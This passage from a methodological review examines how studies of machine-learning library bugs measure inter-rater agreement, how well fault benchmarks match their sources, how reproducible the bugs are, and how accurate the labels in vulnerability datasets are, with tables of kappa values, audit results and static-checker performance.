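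Conversely, two good raters can get a low kappa from a handful of borderline cases if almost every record in the sample really is a vulnerability. Kappa is also very uncertain for such a sample. With 100 records, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.65 for the lopsided sample, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the balanced one.

Agreement on each label separately is easier to interpret:

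agreement on a label = 2 × records to which both raters gave it ÷ total number of times either rater gave it

In the lopsided sample this comes to 180 ÷ 188 = 96% for yes and 4 ÷ 12 = 33% for no. The raters recognised vulnerabilities consistently but often disagreed about what to exclude. Neither coefficient shows this difference, but readers can calculate it from the four counts, which take little space to report.

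Shifat and colleagues reported both coefficients for the same OWASP category labels. Before the two annotators reconciled their labels, kappa was 0.76 and AC1 was 0.95. For a yes/no decision on which both raters say yes equally often, these values imply a raw agreement of about 96% and a yes rate of about 10%. In the final data, the annotators assigned 136 of the 1,000 possible pairs of advisory and category, or 14%. They therefore probably treated each advisory as ten yes/no decisions, most of them an easy no. AC1 gives nearly full credit for agreement on the easy cases, so kappa is the better guide to how well the annotators agreed on which risks were present.

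### What the bug studies report

| Study | Kappa | Records behind the score | Labels behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues (2019) | Near 0, then 0.82, then above 0.90 | Repeated checks, from 5% to 100% of posts | Bug type, root cause, effect |
| Lai and colleagues (2024) | 0.895 | All records, at the first full reading | Seven kinds of label |
| Yu and colleagues (2025) | 0.5, then above 0.8, then above 0.9 twice | Four rounds covering 60% of 308 bugs | Symptom, root cause, training or inference |
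| Ma and colleagues (2025) | 0.84 on average | Five rounds covering half of 849 issues | Symptom, root cause, fix pattern |
| Shifat and colleagues (2026) | 0.76 | 100 advisories | Ten risk categories |
| Shiri Harzevili and colleagues (2023) | None | – | – |

The scores are hard to compare because the teams measured agreement at different stages of labelling. Islam and colleagues measured it after labelling 5% of the posts, again at 10%, and then after every further 10%. The first kappa was close to 0, meaning the two raters agreed about as often as they would have by chance. After a training session to clarify what the labels meant, the next kappa was 0.82.

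That second check included the first 5% of posts, which the raters had already labelled once. If they agreed perfectly on those after the training, and the mix of labels was similar in the old and new posts, their kappa on the new posts would have been only about 0.64. The later scores, all above 0.90, are also ambiguous, because the raters discussed and settled their disagreements after about every 10% of the posts, and the paper doesn't make clear whether each score covers only the latest posts or also the ones they had settled.

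Yu and colleagues separated the stages more cleanly. After a pilot on some of their bugs from distributed-training frameworks, two of the researchers independently labelled the rest in four rounds of about 46 bugs each. Kappa was 0.5 in the first round, even though the raters had just built the categories. After long discussions with a third researcher, it rose above 0.8 in the second round and above 0.9 in the last two.

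The 0.5 may be the most informative of these scores. It measures how well two people with the same finished category list and much shared practice agreed on bugs they had not discussed. A new reader with only the published list would probably do no better. The higher scores reflect the raters learning to agree with each other, which makes the dataset more consistent but does not help an outsider apply the categories.

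Ma and colleagues report a single average agreement of 0.84 across three kinds of label and five rounds. Agreement in the first round could have been much lower, since scores of 0.5, 0.85, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 would also average 0.84. The categories were still changing during these rounds, so an early disagreement may have come from a missing category rather than a misreading.

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues relied on consensus and report no agreement coefficient. According to their 2022 preprint, they inspected the candidate commits separately to decide which were vulnerabilities, but two authors worked together to assign the types, causes, symptoms and fixes. They could therefore have calculated a kappa for the first decision but not for the labels, because two people working together produce only one set.

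Discussion can produce better labels than either rater would choose alone, so the missing agreement coefficient doesn't mean the labels are poor. But readers can't tell which results are sensitive to the raters' judgment. Even with 90% raw agreement, which would be good for root causes, about 68 of the 683 records would have had disputed labels. Data Type leads Memory by only seven records, so resolving those disputes differently could reverse their order.

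### What a high score leaves open

Training can improve agreement by clarifying a vague definition or by teaching both raters a rule that never appears in the paper, such as "call it an API problem if the fix changes a function call". Having a third person code the same items using only the written instructions can help show which happened. *Reflective Computing* (2026), a study that scored published interactive systems, came close to this test. Its second coder had not helped develop the scoring scheme and received only the frozen codebook and a shuffled list of systems. All the reliability estimates come from the first round, before the two coders discussed anything.

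Raters in machine-learning bug studies are seldom independent of both the classification scheme and each other. In Islam and colleagues' study, one of the two raters had also finalised the classification scheme, and in the BugReAct study the second person was not blind to the first one's labels.

A score calculated before discussion also describes different labels from the published ones. After measuring an agreement score of 0.895, Lai and colleagues revised their labelling strategy and went through all the data again. The final labels are probably better, but nobody measured how far two people would agree on them. Calculating kappa after the raters have settled their differences is the opposite mistake, because it measures only how thorough the discussion was.

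Lai and colleagues report a single kappa of 0.895 for seven kinds of label, from a yes/no decision on whether a record is a vulnerability to a choice among 72 CWE types, and don't explain how they combined them. If 0.895 is an average, six kinds of label could have had a kappa of 0.95 and the seventh only 0.57. Disagreement over fix patterns would affect one part of the results, but disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability would affect every count in the paper.

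Researchers can also raise agreement by removing difficult records first. Ma and colleagues kept 849 of 1,569 issues, dropping some because the descriptions were too vague for anyone to reproduce the bug and some because nobody had commented on them. This filtering is a reasonable way to get dependable labels, and the two authors who did it agreed well, with a kappa of 0.86. But the kappa of 0.84 for the labels applies to clearly described issues, and two readers would probably agree less on an ordinary bug report.

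Finally, raters can agree and both be wrong. Suppose two people each label 90 of 100 records correctly on a yes/no question. If their mistakes fall on different records, they agree on 80. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1. Shared mistakes are likely when both people read the same misleading commit message, have the same gap in their knowledge, or start from the same draft by a language model, as in the study of PyTorch's compiler. Measuring accuracy therefore requires a check against something other than the raters' opinions, even when kappa is 1.

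### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa applies to two raters who each give every record one label. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha, which researchers have used since the 1970s to analyse texts, covers more situations:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

In the lopsided sample, the raters disagreed on 8 of the 100 records, so the observed disagreement is 0.08. To estimate chance disagreement, alpha pools all 200 labels, 188 yes and 12 no. The probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ is 2 × 188 × 12 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.113. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.113 = 0.29, the same as kappa after rounding. Alpha is 0.84 for the balanced sample, so switching from kappa to alpha does not remove the paradox.

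Alpha does help in three other cases. The first is when there are more than two raters, such as the three people who marked faulty code for DistDebug-Bench. Kappa would give a separate value for each pair of raters, but alpha gives one value for the whole group.

Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing labels. If three people share 300 records so that two of them read each one, alpha uses all 600 labels. Researchers can choose how to treat "Unknown", the label Ma and colleagues used when an issue did not reveal its cause or fix. If "Unknown" is an ordinary category, two raters who both choose it count as agreeing. If it is a missing value, the score covers only cases in which both raters named a cause. These scores measure different things, so a paper needs to state which treatment it used.

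The third case is records with several labels, like 37 of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled. Alpha can use any rule for how far apart two answers are. Suppose one annotator chooses prompt injection and excessive agency, and the other chooses only excessive agency. A simple rule is to take the fraction of the chosen labels that only one annotator picked, which here is one of two, or half a disagreement. Standard kappa would either treat the two answers as completely different or need a separate calculation for each category.

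*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) is a guide to calculating alpha with the analysis program Atlas.ti. It rejects raw percentages of agreement as a measure of reliability because they do not account for agreement by chance. It also notes that few software-engineering studies test how reliable their coding is.

### Are there passing marks?

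Lai and colleagues call an agreement score of 0.895 "almost perfect", a label from the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Wongpakaran and colleagues list two other scales, by Altman and by Fleiss. The three scales label the same values differently.

| Kappa | Where it occurs | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | The lopsided sample | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.5 | Yu and colleagues, first round | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
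| 0.76 | Shifat and colleagues | Substantial | Good | Excellent |
| 0.895 | Lai and colleagues | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

Landis and Koch based their boundaries for interpreting kappa on personal opinion. No fixed boundary can work equally well for every study, because kappa also depends on the number of categories and how evenly raters use them. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time, all categories are equally common, and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong categories. Their kappa is 0.49 with two categories, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. On Landis and Koch's scale, equally accurate raters would have "moderate" agreement on a yes/no question and "substantial" agreement on a list of ten root causes.

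Researchers disagree about whether Landis and Koch's scale applies to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this use inappropriate because kappa and AC1 values are not comparable. Wongpakaran and colleagues use the scale for both, and the blood-cell study counts 0.80 or more as excellent for either. The objection seems right, because random answers can produce an AC1 of 0.87.

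Researchers who set an agreement threshold in advance can't call whatever they get satisfactory. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* required a kappa of at least 0.60 for each of eight yes/no fields, which two coders had filled in for 30 shared items. Four fields failed, so the team amended its codebook and tried again, and every field then passed. Without the threshold, the team might have reported an average and left the codebook unchanged.

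The same study also shows how arbitrary passing or failing can be. One field failed with 90% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.526, while another passed with 87% and 0.659. The published figures for the failed field fit only one set of counts: both coders said yes to two items, one coder alone said yes to three more, and both said no to 25. If the coders had agreed on one more item, kappa would have been at least 0.63 and the field would have passed.

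The team made an exception for fields in which at least 85% of the answers were yes, judging them by raw agreement with a threshold of 90%. The failed field had 88% no answers and would have passed if the exception had also covered fields with at least 85% no answers. The failure was useful, however, because it suggested that the coders were reading the definition differently. They agreed on only two of the five items that either had marked yes, and every disagreement went in the same direction. In the second round, the field's kappa was 0.79.

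Social scientists who use alpha often require 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. In *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering*, Díaz, Pérez and colleagues (2021) used 0.80 to decide when to stop having two people screen every paper. Once alpha reached that level, the two screeners divided the remaining papers between them, with occasional shared batches to check that they still agreed. This is a more practical use of a threshold than choosing a verbal label for the result.

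### When to report agreement

Not all qualitative research needs an agreement coefficient. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) quotes a review by McDonald and colleagues, who write that for many methods reliability measures "don't make sense" and may be harmful. If a researcher aims to offer a well-argued interpretation of interviews, another person's different interpretation is not an error, and requiring the two to match could push both towards the most superficial reading.

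Díaz and colleagues set out the arguments for and against measuring agreement between raters. Measuring it can improve a list of categories, make the list easier to explain to others, and show that the researchers worked consistently. Critics object that it assumes the data have a single correct reading. A common reply is that agreement shows only that people working within the same framework can reach a shared interpretation, which need not be the one true meaning.

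*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reporting agreement between coders in studies that apply a codebook or count categories, but considers it the wrong criterion for reflexive thematic analysis, where the researcher's interpretation is the instrument. Machine-learning bug studies both interpret and count, at different stages. Open coding is partly interpretive, and a team can defend a new category without an agreement coefficient. But a team that reports that 31.4% of vulnerabilities have a certain cause is counting, and its figure assumes that other people would classify the vulnerabilities the same way.

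According to Díaz and colleagues, whether a study needs several raters depends on how controversial the judgments are, how practical it is to have several people make them, and whether the researchers believe they are describing something that exists independently of them. All three favour using several raters for root causes, because the labels are disputable, the records are usually short, and the researchers present the share of bugs they assign to each cause as a fact about software.

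The software-engineering research community has its own rules for reporting agreement, in ACM SIGSOFT's *Empirical Standards for Software Engineering*. As Díaz and colleagues summarise them, researchers who measure agreement must report:

- which properties they rated
- how many raters judged each property
- how the raters worked independently
- how they resolved disagreements
- whether the ratings are unordered categories, ranks or numbers
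- a suitable statistic

These attributes are classed as essential. Ralph (2020) writes in *Empirical Standards for Software Engineering Research* that no scholarly venue should publish a study that lacks an essential attribute unless its authors have a compelling justification, though he also tells reviewers to be flexible.

Agreement between raters differs from consistency. If one rater always scores the severity of flaws one point higher than another does, their scores are perfectly consistent but never agree. Root causes have no order, so only agreement makes sense for them.

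Lai and colleagues meet most of these requirements by naming the seven kinds of label, the two independent raters, the discussion and the coefficient. The requirements would still allow them to publish one number for all seven kinds. A separate table of the two raters' first labels for each kind would let readers calculate any coefficient they prefer and see which pairs of categories the raters confused. A pair they often confused, such as a missing check and faulty logic, may need a clearer definition or may belong in one category.

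## Checking records against their sources and reproducing the bugs

Two raters who read the same misleading report will often agree on the same wrong label. The person who filed a bug report may have misdiagnosed the problem. A forum answer can list several suggestions, and the person who accepts it may not know which one helped. A fixing commit can mix the repair with renamed variables and new log messages.

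Researchers can rely less on raters' opinions by comparing a record with its source, and by running the faulty code to see whether the reported problem appears and the reported fix removes it.

### Why training makes bugs hard to reproduce

Reproducing a library bug can take a single call, with no dataset or trained model. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses a language model to turn CVE records into tests. In one example, a third flaw in QuantizeAndDequantizeV2, the pipeline extracts instructions to call the operation on a tensor holding one number, 2.5, with `axis` set to about 2.1 billion. In TensorFlow versions before 2.11.1, this call can access heap memory outside the user's control.

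A bug in a deep learning program often appears only during training, so reproducing it requires the data, the training settings and the right library versions. Reports often leave these out. Of the Stack Overflow posts that Shah, Rahman and Khomh collected for *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024), about 73% described the data, about 53% gave the training settings, and 47% lacked information about software dependencies.

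Randomness also makes bugs harder to reproduce. Training starts from random weights, and parallel hardware can add up numbers in a different order each time. Shah and colleagues cite measurements in which the same code and data gave results that varied by 3% to 7%. If a fix raises accuracy by two points in one run, that may be due to chance.

In *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues read 1,777 records from GitHub and 1,296 from Stack Overflow to find 100 reproducible bugs for a benchmark called Defects4ML. Only 3.5% of the GitHub records and 2.9% of the Stack Overflow records passed their filters. None of the 169 published records they took from Humbatova and colleagues passed.

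The team also dropped records that involved Python versions older than 3.6, other frameworks or ordinary programming mistakes, so these percentages don't mean that 97% of bugs are impossible to reproduce. For the remaining records, the main obstacles were missing dependencies and data. Only ten of the GitHub bugs they kept came with a test from the original project that could confirm the fix. For the others, the team relied on the commit message or the accepted answer, as most root-cause studies do.

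### An audit of five benchmarks

A fault benchmark is a collection of buggy programs paired with fixed versions, used to evaluate tools that find or repair bugs. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) checked whether the "real" faults in such benchmarks match the reports they came from. They released the audit in 2024 and revised it in October 2026. It covers bugs in programs that use deep-learning libraries, not bugs inside the libraries, so its error rates don't apply to studies of library bugs.

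The auditors found five collections that gave a source for each fault and code for both the faulty and fixed versions. TFBugs2018 comes from the 2018 study of TensorFlow programs, and Defects4ML is the benchmark by Morovati and colleagues. The makers of DeepLocalize and DeepFD built them to evaluate their own tools for locating faults in a model, and the makers of SFData built it to evaluate their tool for repairing tensor-shape errors.

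The five benchmarks contain 490 faults, and the auditors could analyse 305 of them. They excluded 130 of the 151 faults in TFBugs2018, 78 of them because no link to the source was available. They also excluded 32 from Defects4ML, including seven "bugs" whose buggy and fixed versions were identical or differed only in variable names and print statements.

The auditors then applied four realism criteria:

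1. The buggy code matches the code in the source.
2. The fix matches the fix in the source.
3. The training data match the data mentioned in the source.
4. The training data are realistic, meaning a known dataset or one that somebody collected or generated by a sound procedure, and not just random numbers.

They applied the first two fairly generously, ignoring added print statements and, where a Stack Overflow answer made several suggestions, accepting a fix that used any of them. Two authors analysed every benchmark independently and settled disagreements in meetings, but the paper gives no agreement coefficient.

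| Benchmark | Faults | Analysed | Code matches | Fix matches | Data match | Data realistic | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 151 | 21 | 16 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 4 (19%) |
| DeepLocalize | 41 | 38 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 11 (29%) |
| DeepFD | 52 | 36 | 14 | 14 | 29 | 22 | 2 (6%) |
| Defects4ML | 100 | 68 | 58 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 29 (43%) |
| SFData | 146 | 142 | 50 | 114 | 102 | 23 | 1 (1%) |
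| All five | 490 | 305 | 161 | 222 | 219 | 130 | 47 (15.4%) |

Only 47 of the 305 faults (15%) met all four criteria. SFData supplies almost half of the analysed faults but only one of the 47. Posts about tensor shapes often use placeholder data, because only the shape matters. Without SFData, the share rises to 46 of 163, or 28%. The paper's running text gives higher match counts for DeepFD, 23 and 21, but these are DeepLocalize's figures.

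### How a fault changes on its way into a benchmark

One fault in DeepLocalize comes from a Stack Overflow post about a regression model. The poster had trained the model on a file called "Phenols-toxicity.csv", and it predicted zero whenever the true value was negative. According to the accepted answer, the cause was a ReLU activation in the output layer, which turns every negative number into zero.

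DeepLocalize did not use that file. The post listed the expected target values to illustrate the wrong predictions, and DeepLocalize copied this list into a new file, split it into eight columns and used it as the whole training set. The new file contains no input features, so a model trained on it can only learn to predict some target values from others. The original symptom may well still appear, because a ReLU output can't produce a negative number, but any measured improvement from the fix has no bearing on the task in the post.

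Other changes add causes that were missing from the source. In some DeepFD faults, the buggy version uses 20% less training data than the source, and the fixed version restores it. A tool could score well on these faults by detecting the missing data. In another DeepFD fault, a handwritten-digit classifier reached only 10% accuracy because its author had rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's fix also changes two activation functions and the batch size, and one of the new activations is unsuitable for the task.

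The fourth criterion, realism, is more debatable than the others. In one post, the author wanted to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set, but the code trained on 10,000 rows of ones and 10,000 rows of zeros. DeepFD copied these data exactly, so the fault matches its source but isn't realistic. Jahangirova and colleagues argue that a model trained on such data doesn't represent practical systems. But somebody did make this mistake, and developers often try out code on toy data. A researcher studying which mistakes people make could reasonably keep the fault, while one testing whether a repair tool works on realistic models should drop it.

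### What the benchmarks contain

The auditors compared each buggy version with its fixed version and labelled every difference with a fault type from the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues, which three of the five auditors had helped to build. The 305 bugs contain 547 faults, an average of 1.8 per bug. About 38% of the bugs combine several faults, and one bug in Defects4ML has 13.

The makers' own changes inflate some of these counts. DeepFD, whose fixes match their sources least often, has the highest average at 3.2 faults per bug. But the average for the 90 faults that the auditors later tried to reproduce is 1.7, so altered fixes can't explain most of the combinations of faults. Such combinations are a problem for studies that assign one root cause per bug. If a fix changes both the activation function and the loss function, the researchers have to decide which one caused the bug, or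 rerun the program with each change separately.

The mix is also narrow, because 84% of the faults come from Stack Overflow. Keras is used in 71% of the programs and TensorFlow in the rest. Wrong activation functions, wrong preprocessing and missing layers account for 186 of the 547 individual faults, and 16 fault types occur only once. Of the 90 bugs that use an established public dataset, 52 use MNIST. The shares therefore describe beginners' classification exercises better than they describe large systems in use.

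### Twenty runs of each fault

The auditors next tried to reproduce the faults. For SFData, they dropped the two criteria on data because a wrong shape can crash a program regardless of the tensor's values. This raised the number of eligible faults from 47 to 90. They ran both versions of each fault 20 times.

If the reported symptom was a crash, the buggy version had to fail in all 20 runs and the fixed version had to finish in all 20. If the symptom was poor performance, the worst fixed run had to be at least as good as the best buggy run, and the difference had to be statistically significant and more than negligible.

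| Benchmark | Tried | Reproduced | Stable across 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 4 | 0 | – |
| DeepLocalize | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepFD | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defects4ML | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| SFData | 44 | 29 | 29 |
| All five | 90 | 49 (54%) | 46 (51%) |

The paper does not explain how three DeepLocalize faults could pass these tests and still count as unstable. Outside SFData, 17 faults met all four criteria and were stable. At most one SFData fault did too, so no more than 18 of the original 490 passed every check.

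The rule for poor performance is strict because the worst of 20 fixed runs must beat the best of 20 buggy runs. Suppose accuracy is normally distributed across runs, with the same standard deviation for both versions. The best buggy run will typically be about 1.87 standard deviations above the buggy average, and the worst fixed run will be the same distance below the fixed average. A fix must therefore raise average accuracy by about 3.7 standard deviations to have an even chance of passing. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a fix that raises average accuracy by 5 points would usually fail.

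Of the 41 faults that the auditors couldn't reproduce, 19 failed because of old versions of Python or the libraries. TFBugs2018 and SFData list no versions, and the auditors couldn't install the ones recommended for DeepLocalize and DeepFD, so they ran these four benchmarks on recent software. The 54% therefore partly reflects how quickly the libraries change. Packaging each bug in a container with the software versions it needs would solve this problem in future benchmarks.

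Defects4ML lists exact versions for each bug, and its makers had reproduced all 100, but the auditors reproduced only 12 of the 29 they tried. Among the 17 failures, the fixed version was not significantly better than the buggy one in nine cases and was worse in two, the code stopped with errors in four, and the auditors could not install the old TensorFlow in two. The makers' tests are easier to pass because they compare average results, mostly over ten runs.

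### Why other studies reproduced more

Shah and colleagues reproduced 148 of 165 deep-learning bugs (90%). *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports reproducing 60 of 89 bugs (67%) in programs from Stack Overflow. *RepGen* (2026) reports reproducing 85 of 106 (80%) with a tool in which a language model writes the code that triggers the bug, while the best of 24 ways of using a language model without the tool reached 60%. An earlier paper by the five researchers behind the audit, *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023), found only nine usable faults among 58 from DeepFD.

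| Study | Tried | Reproduced | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morovati and colleagues | 3,073 records | 100 (3%) | A relevant bug that occurs with known dependencies and available data |
| *Repairing DNN Architecture* | 58 | 9 (16%) | A match with the source and a significant difference between versions |
| Jahangirova and colleagues | 90 | 49 (54%) | The fault and its fix over 20 runs, after a check against the source |
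| *Improved Detection and Diagnosis* | 89 | 60 (67%) | The reported symptom, with small repairs to the code |
| *RepGen* | 106 | 85 (80%) | The bug, using code written by a language model |
| Shah and colleagues | 165 | 148 (90%) | The same error message, or a result within 5% of the reported one |

Much of the gap comes from different criteria for reproducing a bug. Shah and colleagues required the buggy program to misbehave as reported. For bugs without an error message, they averaged five runs and accepted a result within 5% of the reported figure. They did not have to show that the fix worked, a test that nine of the Defects4ML faults failed in the audit.

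The researchers also filled gaps in the reports by generating data, rebuilding networks from descriptions and choosing missing settings. They counted the post with rows of ones and zeros as reproduced after trying batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and between 1 and 10 rounds of training. Choosing settings this way gives a researcher more chances to match the reported figure, but it is still a useful test of whether a developer could recreate the problem from the report. The audit tested whether a benchmark preserves the original fault.

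Shah and colleagues' 90% reproduction rate is probably higher than the rate for the full set of 668 bugs, because their sample of 165 had a different mix. The full set had 30 programming-interface bugs, which often give an error message, and 113 graphics processor (GPU) bugs, so a proportional sample would have had about 7 and 28. The reproduced bugs include 20 programming-interface bugs and only 3 GPU bugs. Even if all 17 bugs they failed to reproduce were GPU bugs, the sample would have had only 20 GPU bugs.

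### Wrong labels in vulnerability datasets

Researchers have also audited vulnerability records, mostly for C and C++ programs such as the Linux kernel and the Chromium browser. The datasets label individual functions as vulnerable, usually because a security fix changed them, and researchers train detection models on these labels. Machine-learning libraries make up at most a small part of this data, but studies of those libraries also rely on fixing commits.

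In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked 70 randomly chosen "vulnerable" labels from each of four datasets. Two raters read the commit, the function and the description of the flaw, and judged whether the changed lines were related to the flaw. The kappa for agreement between the raters was 0.627.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Correct labels |
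|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Artificial test programs | 100% |
| Devign | Commits found by keyword and then checked by people | 80% |
| Big-Vul | Fixing commits linked from vulnerability records | 54% |
| D2A | Warnings from an automatic code checker | 29% |

With 70 labels per dataset, the margin of error for Big-Vul is about 12 points. In 15 of its 32 wrong labels, the linked commit did not fix the recorded vulnerability. Most Chromium records had this problem because Chromium's developers don't normally work on GitHub. Chromium supplies 36% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions. The other errors came from style changes, unrelated edits and tidying in the same commit.

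Devign is the closest parallel to the studies of machine-learning libraries, which also searched commits by keyword and then read the matches. Despite this manual check, five of Devign's 70 labels (7%) came from commits that did not fix a vulnerability. Nine more came from functions that the commit had changed for other reasons. This second error matters less when researchers label whole commits, but it can still lead them to infer the root cause from the wrong lines.

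Other audits of similar data give much lower figures. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found actual vulnerabilities in 47 of 100 labelled functions from Devign and 39 of 100 from Big-Vul. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports a label accuracy of 24% for a dataset derived from Devign. Much of the difference comes from how each audit defined a correct label. Croft and colleagues accepted a function if its changes were relevant to the flaw, and counted unclear cases as correct. Risse and colleagues required that the function itself cause the vulnerability. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* rejected functions when the flaw was spread across several of them.

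This judgement is harder because it depends on context. Risse and colleagues point out that a function is often vulnerable only because of how other code calls it, as with TensorFlow's `axis` flaws.

### Finding the right commit

Wrong links are common partly because correct ones are hard to find. *Automated Mapping of Vulnerability Advisories onto their Fix Commits* (2021) found that NVD's references led to a fixing commit for 11% of the vulnerabilities it studied. Also searching commit messages for the CVE identifier raised this to 22%. *Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?* (2024) found that NVD had a commit link for about 30% of the vulnerabilities that had a patch link in GitHub's advisories, and that the share was higher in recent years.

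*Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits* (2025) followed links by hand, through advisories and other pages, until it reached a commit that could be checked. In one case, it worked back from a release to the last commit before that release. A study that keeps only vulnerabilities with an easy link avoids this work but loses most of the records.

Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone has made such checks. *R+R* (2025) found serious faults in the data behind VulRepair, a tool that had received two quality badges from the computing society ACM, one of them for passing an independent audit.

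### Running the code to test a label

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, tested all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul by running them. An AI agent rebuilt the program as it was before and after the fix, searched for an input that triggered the flaw, and used tools that detect errors such as invalid memory accesses. If the search failed, the agent could reject the label only after showing that the disputed code had run under a suitable attack and explaining from the source why the function was not at fault.

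| Outcome | Big-Vul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label rejected | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Undecided after an attack | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not successfully run | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

PrimeVul's makers had used stricter labelling rules, and the results suggest that these worked. Two authors reviewed 581 cases without seeing the agent's verdicts, and they agreed with at least 90% of its confirmations and 92% of its rejections in each dataset. On 92 Big-Vul functions, the agent's labels agreed with those of Risse and colleagues with a kappa of 0.55, the same as between Risse and colleagues and Croft and colleagues. In most of the disagreements, the agent had triggered a defect that Risse and colleagues did not connect to the reported vulnerability. A defect confirmed in this audit need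 not be the one in the CVE record, or one that an attacker can reach.

Running the code can reveal errors in a vulnerability's record, as it did for one commit to Zstandard, a compression library. The record for CVE-2019-11922 describes a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of parallel operations, and gives the matching weakness type, CWE-362. The fix changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable, but three of them only gained debugging messages. The fourth wrote a byte past the end of its output buffer because nothing checked the remaining space, and the fix added that check. A study based on the record would therefore have counted three extra vulnerable functions and classified the missing check as a race condition.

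Newer datasets have not solved this problem. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) presents 503,332 functions and grades the reliability of each vulnerability label, but it acknowledges "blindly trusting" NVD for the weakness types, which a study of root causes would count.

Checking records by running the code is now fairly cheap. Zhang and Chen estimate that it takes 20 minutes of agent time per function and costs $60,000 in total, or about $1.70 per function. At that price, testing a random 100 of the 683 records from the seven machine-learning libraries would cost under $200, although building old versions of TensorFlow could take much longer than building a small C library.

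## What the findings are good for in testing and defence

Researchers can also check a study by using a tool that looks for the mistakes its categories describe. If developers do make those mistakes, the tool should find more of them in code that nobody has examined. Several teams have tried this.

### Turning fixes into artificial faults

The 2022 preprint by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues includes DeepMut, a tool that applies mutation testing to TensorFlow. Mutation testing makes a small deliberate change to the source code, called a mutant, and then runs the existing tests. A test kills the mutant if it fails. If every test passes, the mutant is alive, and the tests have a gap at that point.

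DeepMut takes its changes from the TensorFlow vulnerabilities that the researchers had traced to mishandled tensor properties, such as an unexpected shape. Developers often repaired these by adding a check, so DeepMut does the reverse and removes checks:

1. It searches the source files for statements that it knows how to change and saves their locations.
2. It changes one of them and recompiles the library.
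3. It runs the test suites and reads the output to see whether any test failed.
4. It records the result and moves on to the next location.

The researchers ran DeepMut on the kernels of TensorFlow 2.7.0, the code that carries out each operation. In about a week it produced more than 3,000 mutants, of which about 1,200 survived. TensorFlow's security team confirmed that the existing tests did not cover these cases and agreed that the tool would help in designing security tests.

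A live mutant shows that someone could delete a particular check without any of those tests failing. That matters in TensorFlow, where the 2020 repair of the `axis` flaw very probably introduced the 2021 flaw. But TensorFlow 2.7.0 contains the check, so a live mutant isn't a vulnerability, and a count of 1,200 live mutants doesn't measure the number of flaws.

Some of the deleted checks may also be redundant. In the researchers' example, an operation repeats a tensor's values to fill a larger shape. DeepMut removed a check that the two shapes are compatible, and no test failed. The next statement in the file is another check, which compares the resulting shape with the requested one and may reject many of the same calls. To find out whether the deleted check mattered, someone would have to look for an input that only that check rejects.

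A test can also kill a mutant and still miss a bug in the same code. For example, a test might call QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 on a one-dimensional tensor with `axis` set to 5 and expect an error. If DeepMut deleted the check on `axis`, the test would fail, so the check would count as covered. The same test would have passed in 2021, when the check rejected 5 but wrongly accepted −2.

Designing DeepMut required only knowing that missing checks exist and what the repairs look like, not the published percentages. The researchers also did not compare it with a tool that deletes statements at random, so it isn't clear how much the vulnerability data added.

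### Five static checkers on 410 known vulnerabilities

The library studies recommended building the rules of machine-learning libraries into static checkers. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023), Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues measured how well existing checkers worked without such rules. They collected 410 fixing commits: 245 from TensorFlow, 60 from MXNet, 58 from PyTorch and 47 from mlpack. They ran five free tools on the affected files as they stood before each fix, compared the lines that drew warnings with the lines the fix changed, and read the matches by hand.

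| Tool | How it examines code | Warnings | Correct warnings | Files with a correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder | Searches the text for risky C and C++ functions | 85 | 9 | 5 |
| RATS | Same method | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Cppcheck | Parses the code and applies fixed patterns | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Infer | Follows values within and between functions | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clang static analyzer | Follows values and paths through the program | 270 | 0 | 0 |

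The Clang figure comes from a separate count with different totals for the other tools (168 warnings for RATS, for example). Flawfinder and RATS flagged two of the same files, so together they found flaws in six files. The paper gives the number of vulnerabilities they detected as five in one place and four in another. Four, five or six out of 410 is about 1.0% to 1.5%. The abstract's "0.01%" is evidently the fraction 0.01 with a percent sign added.

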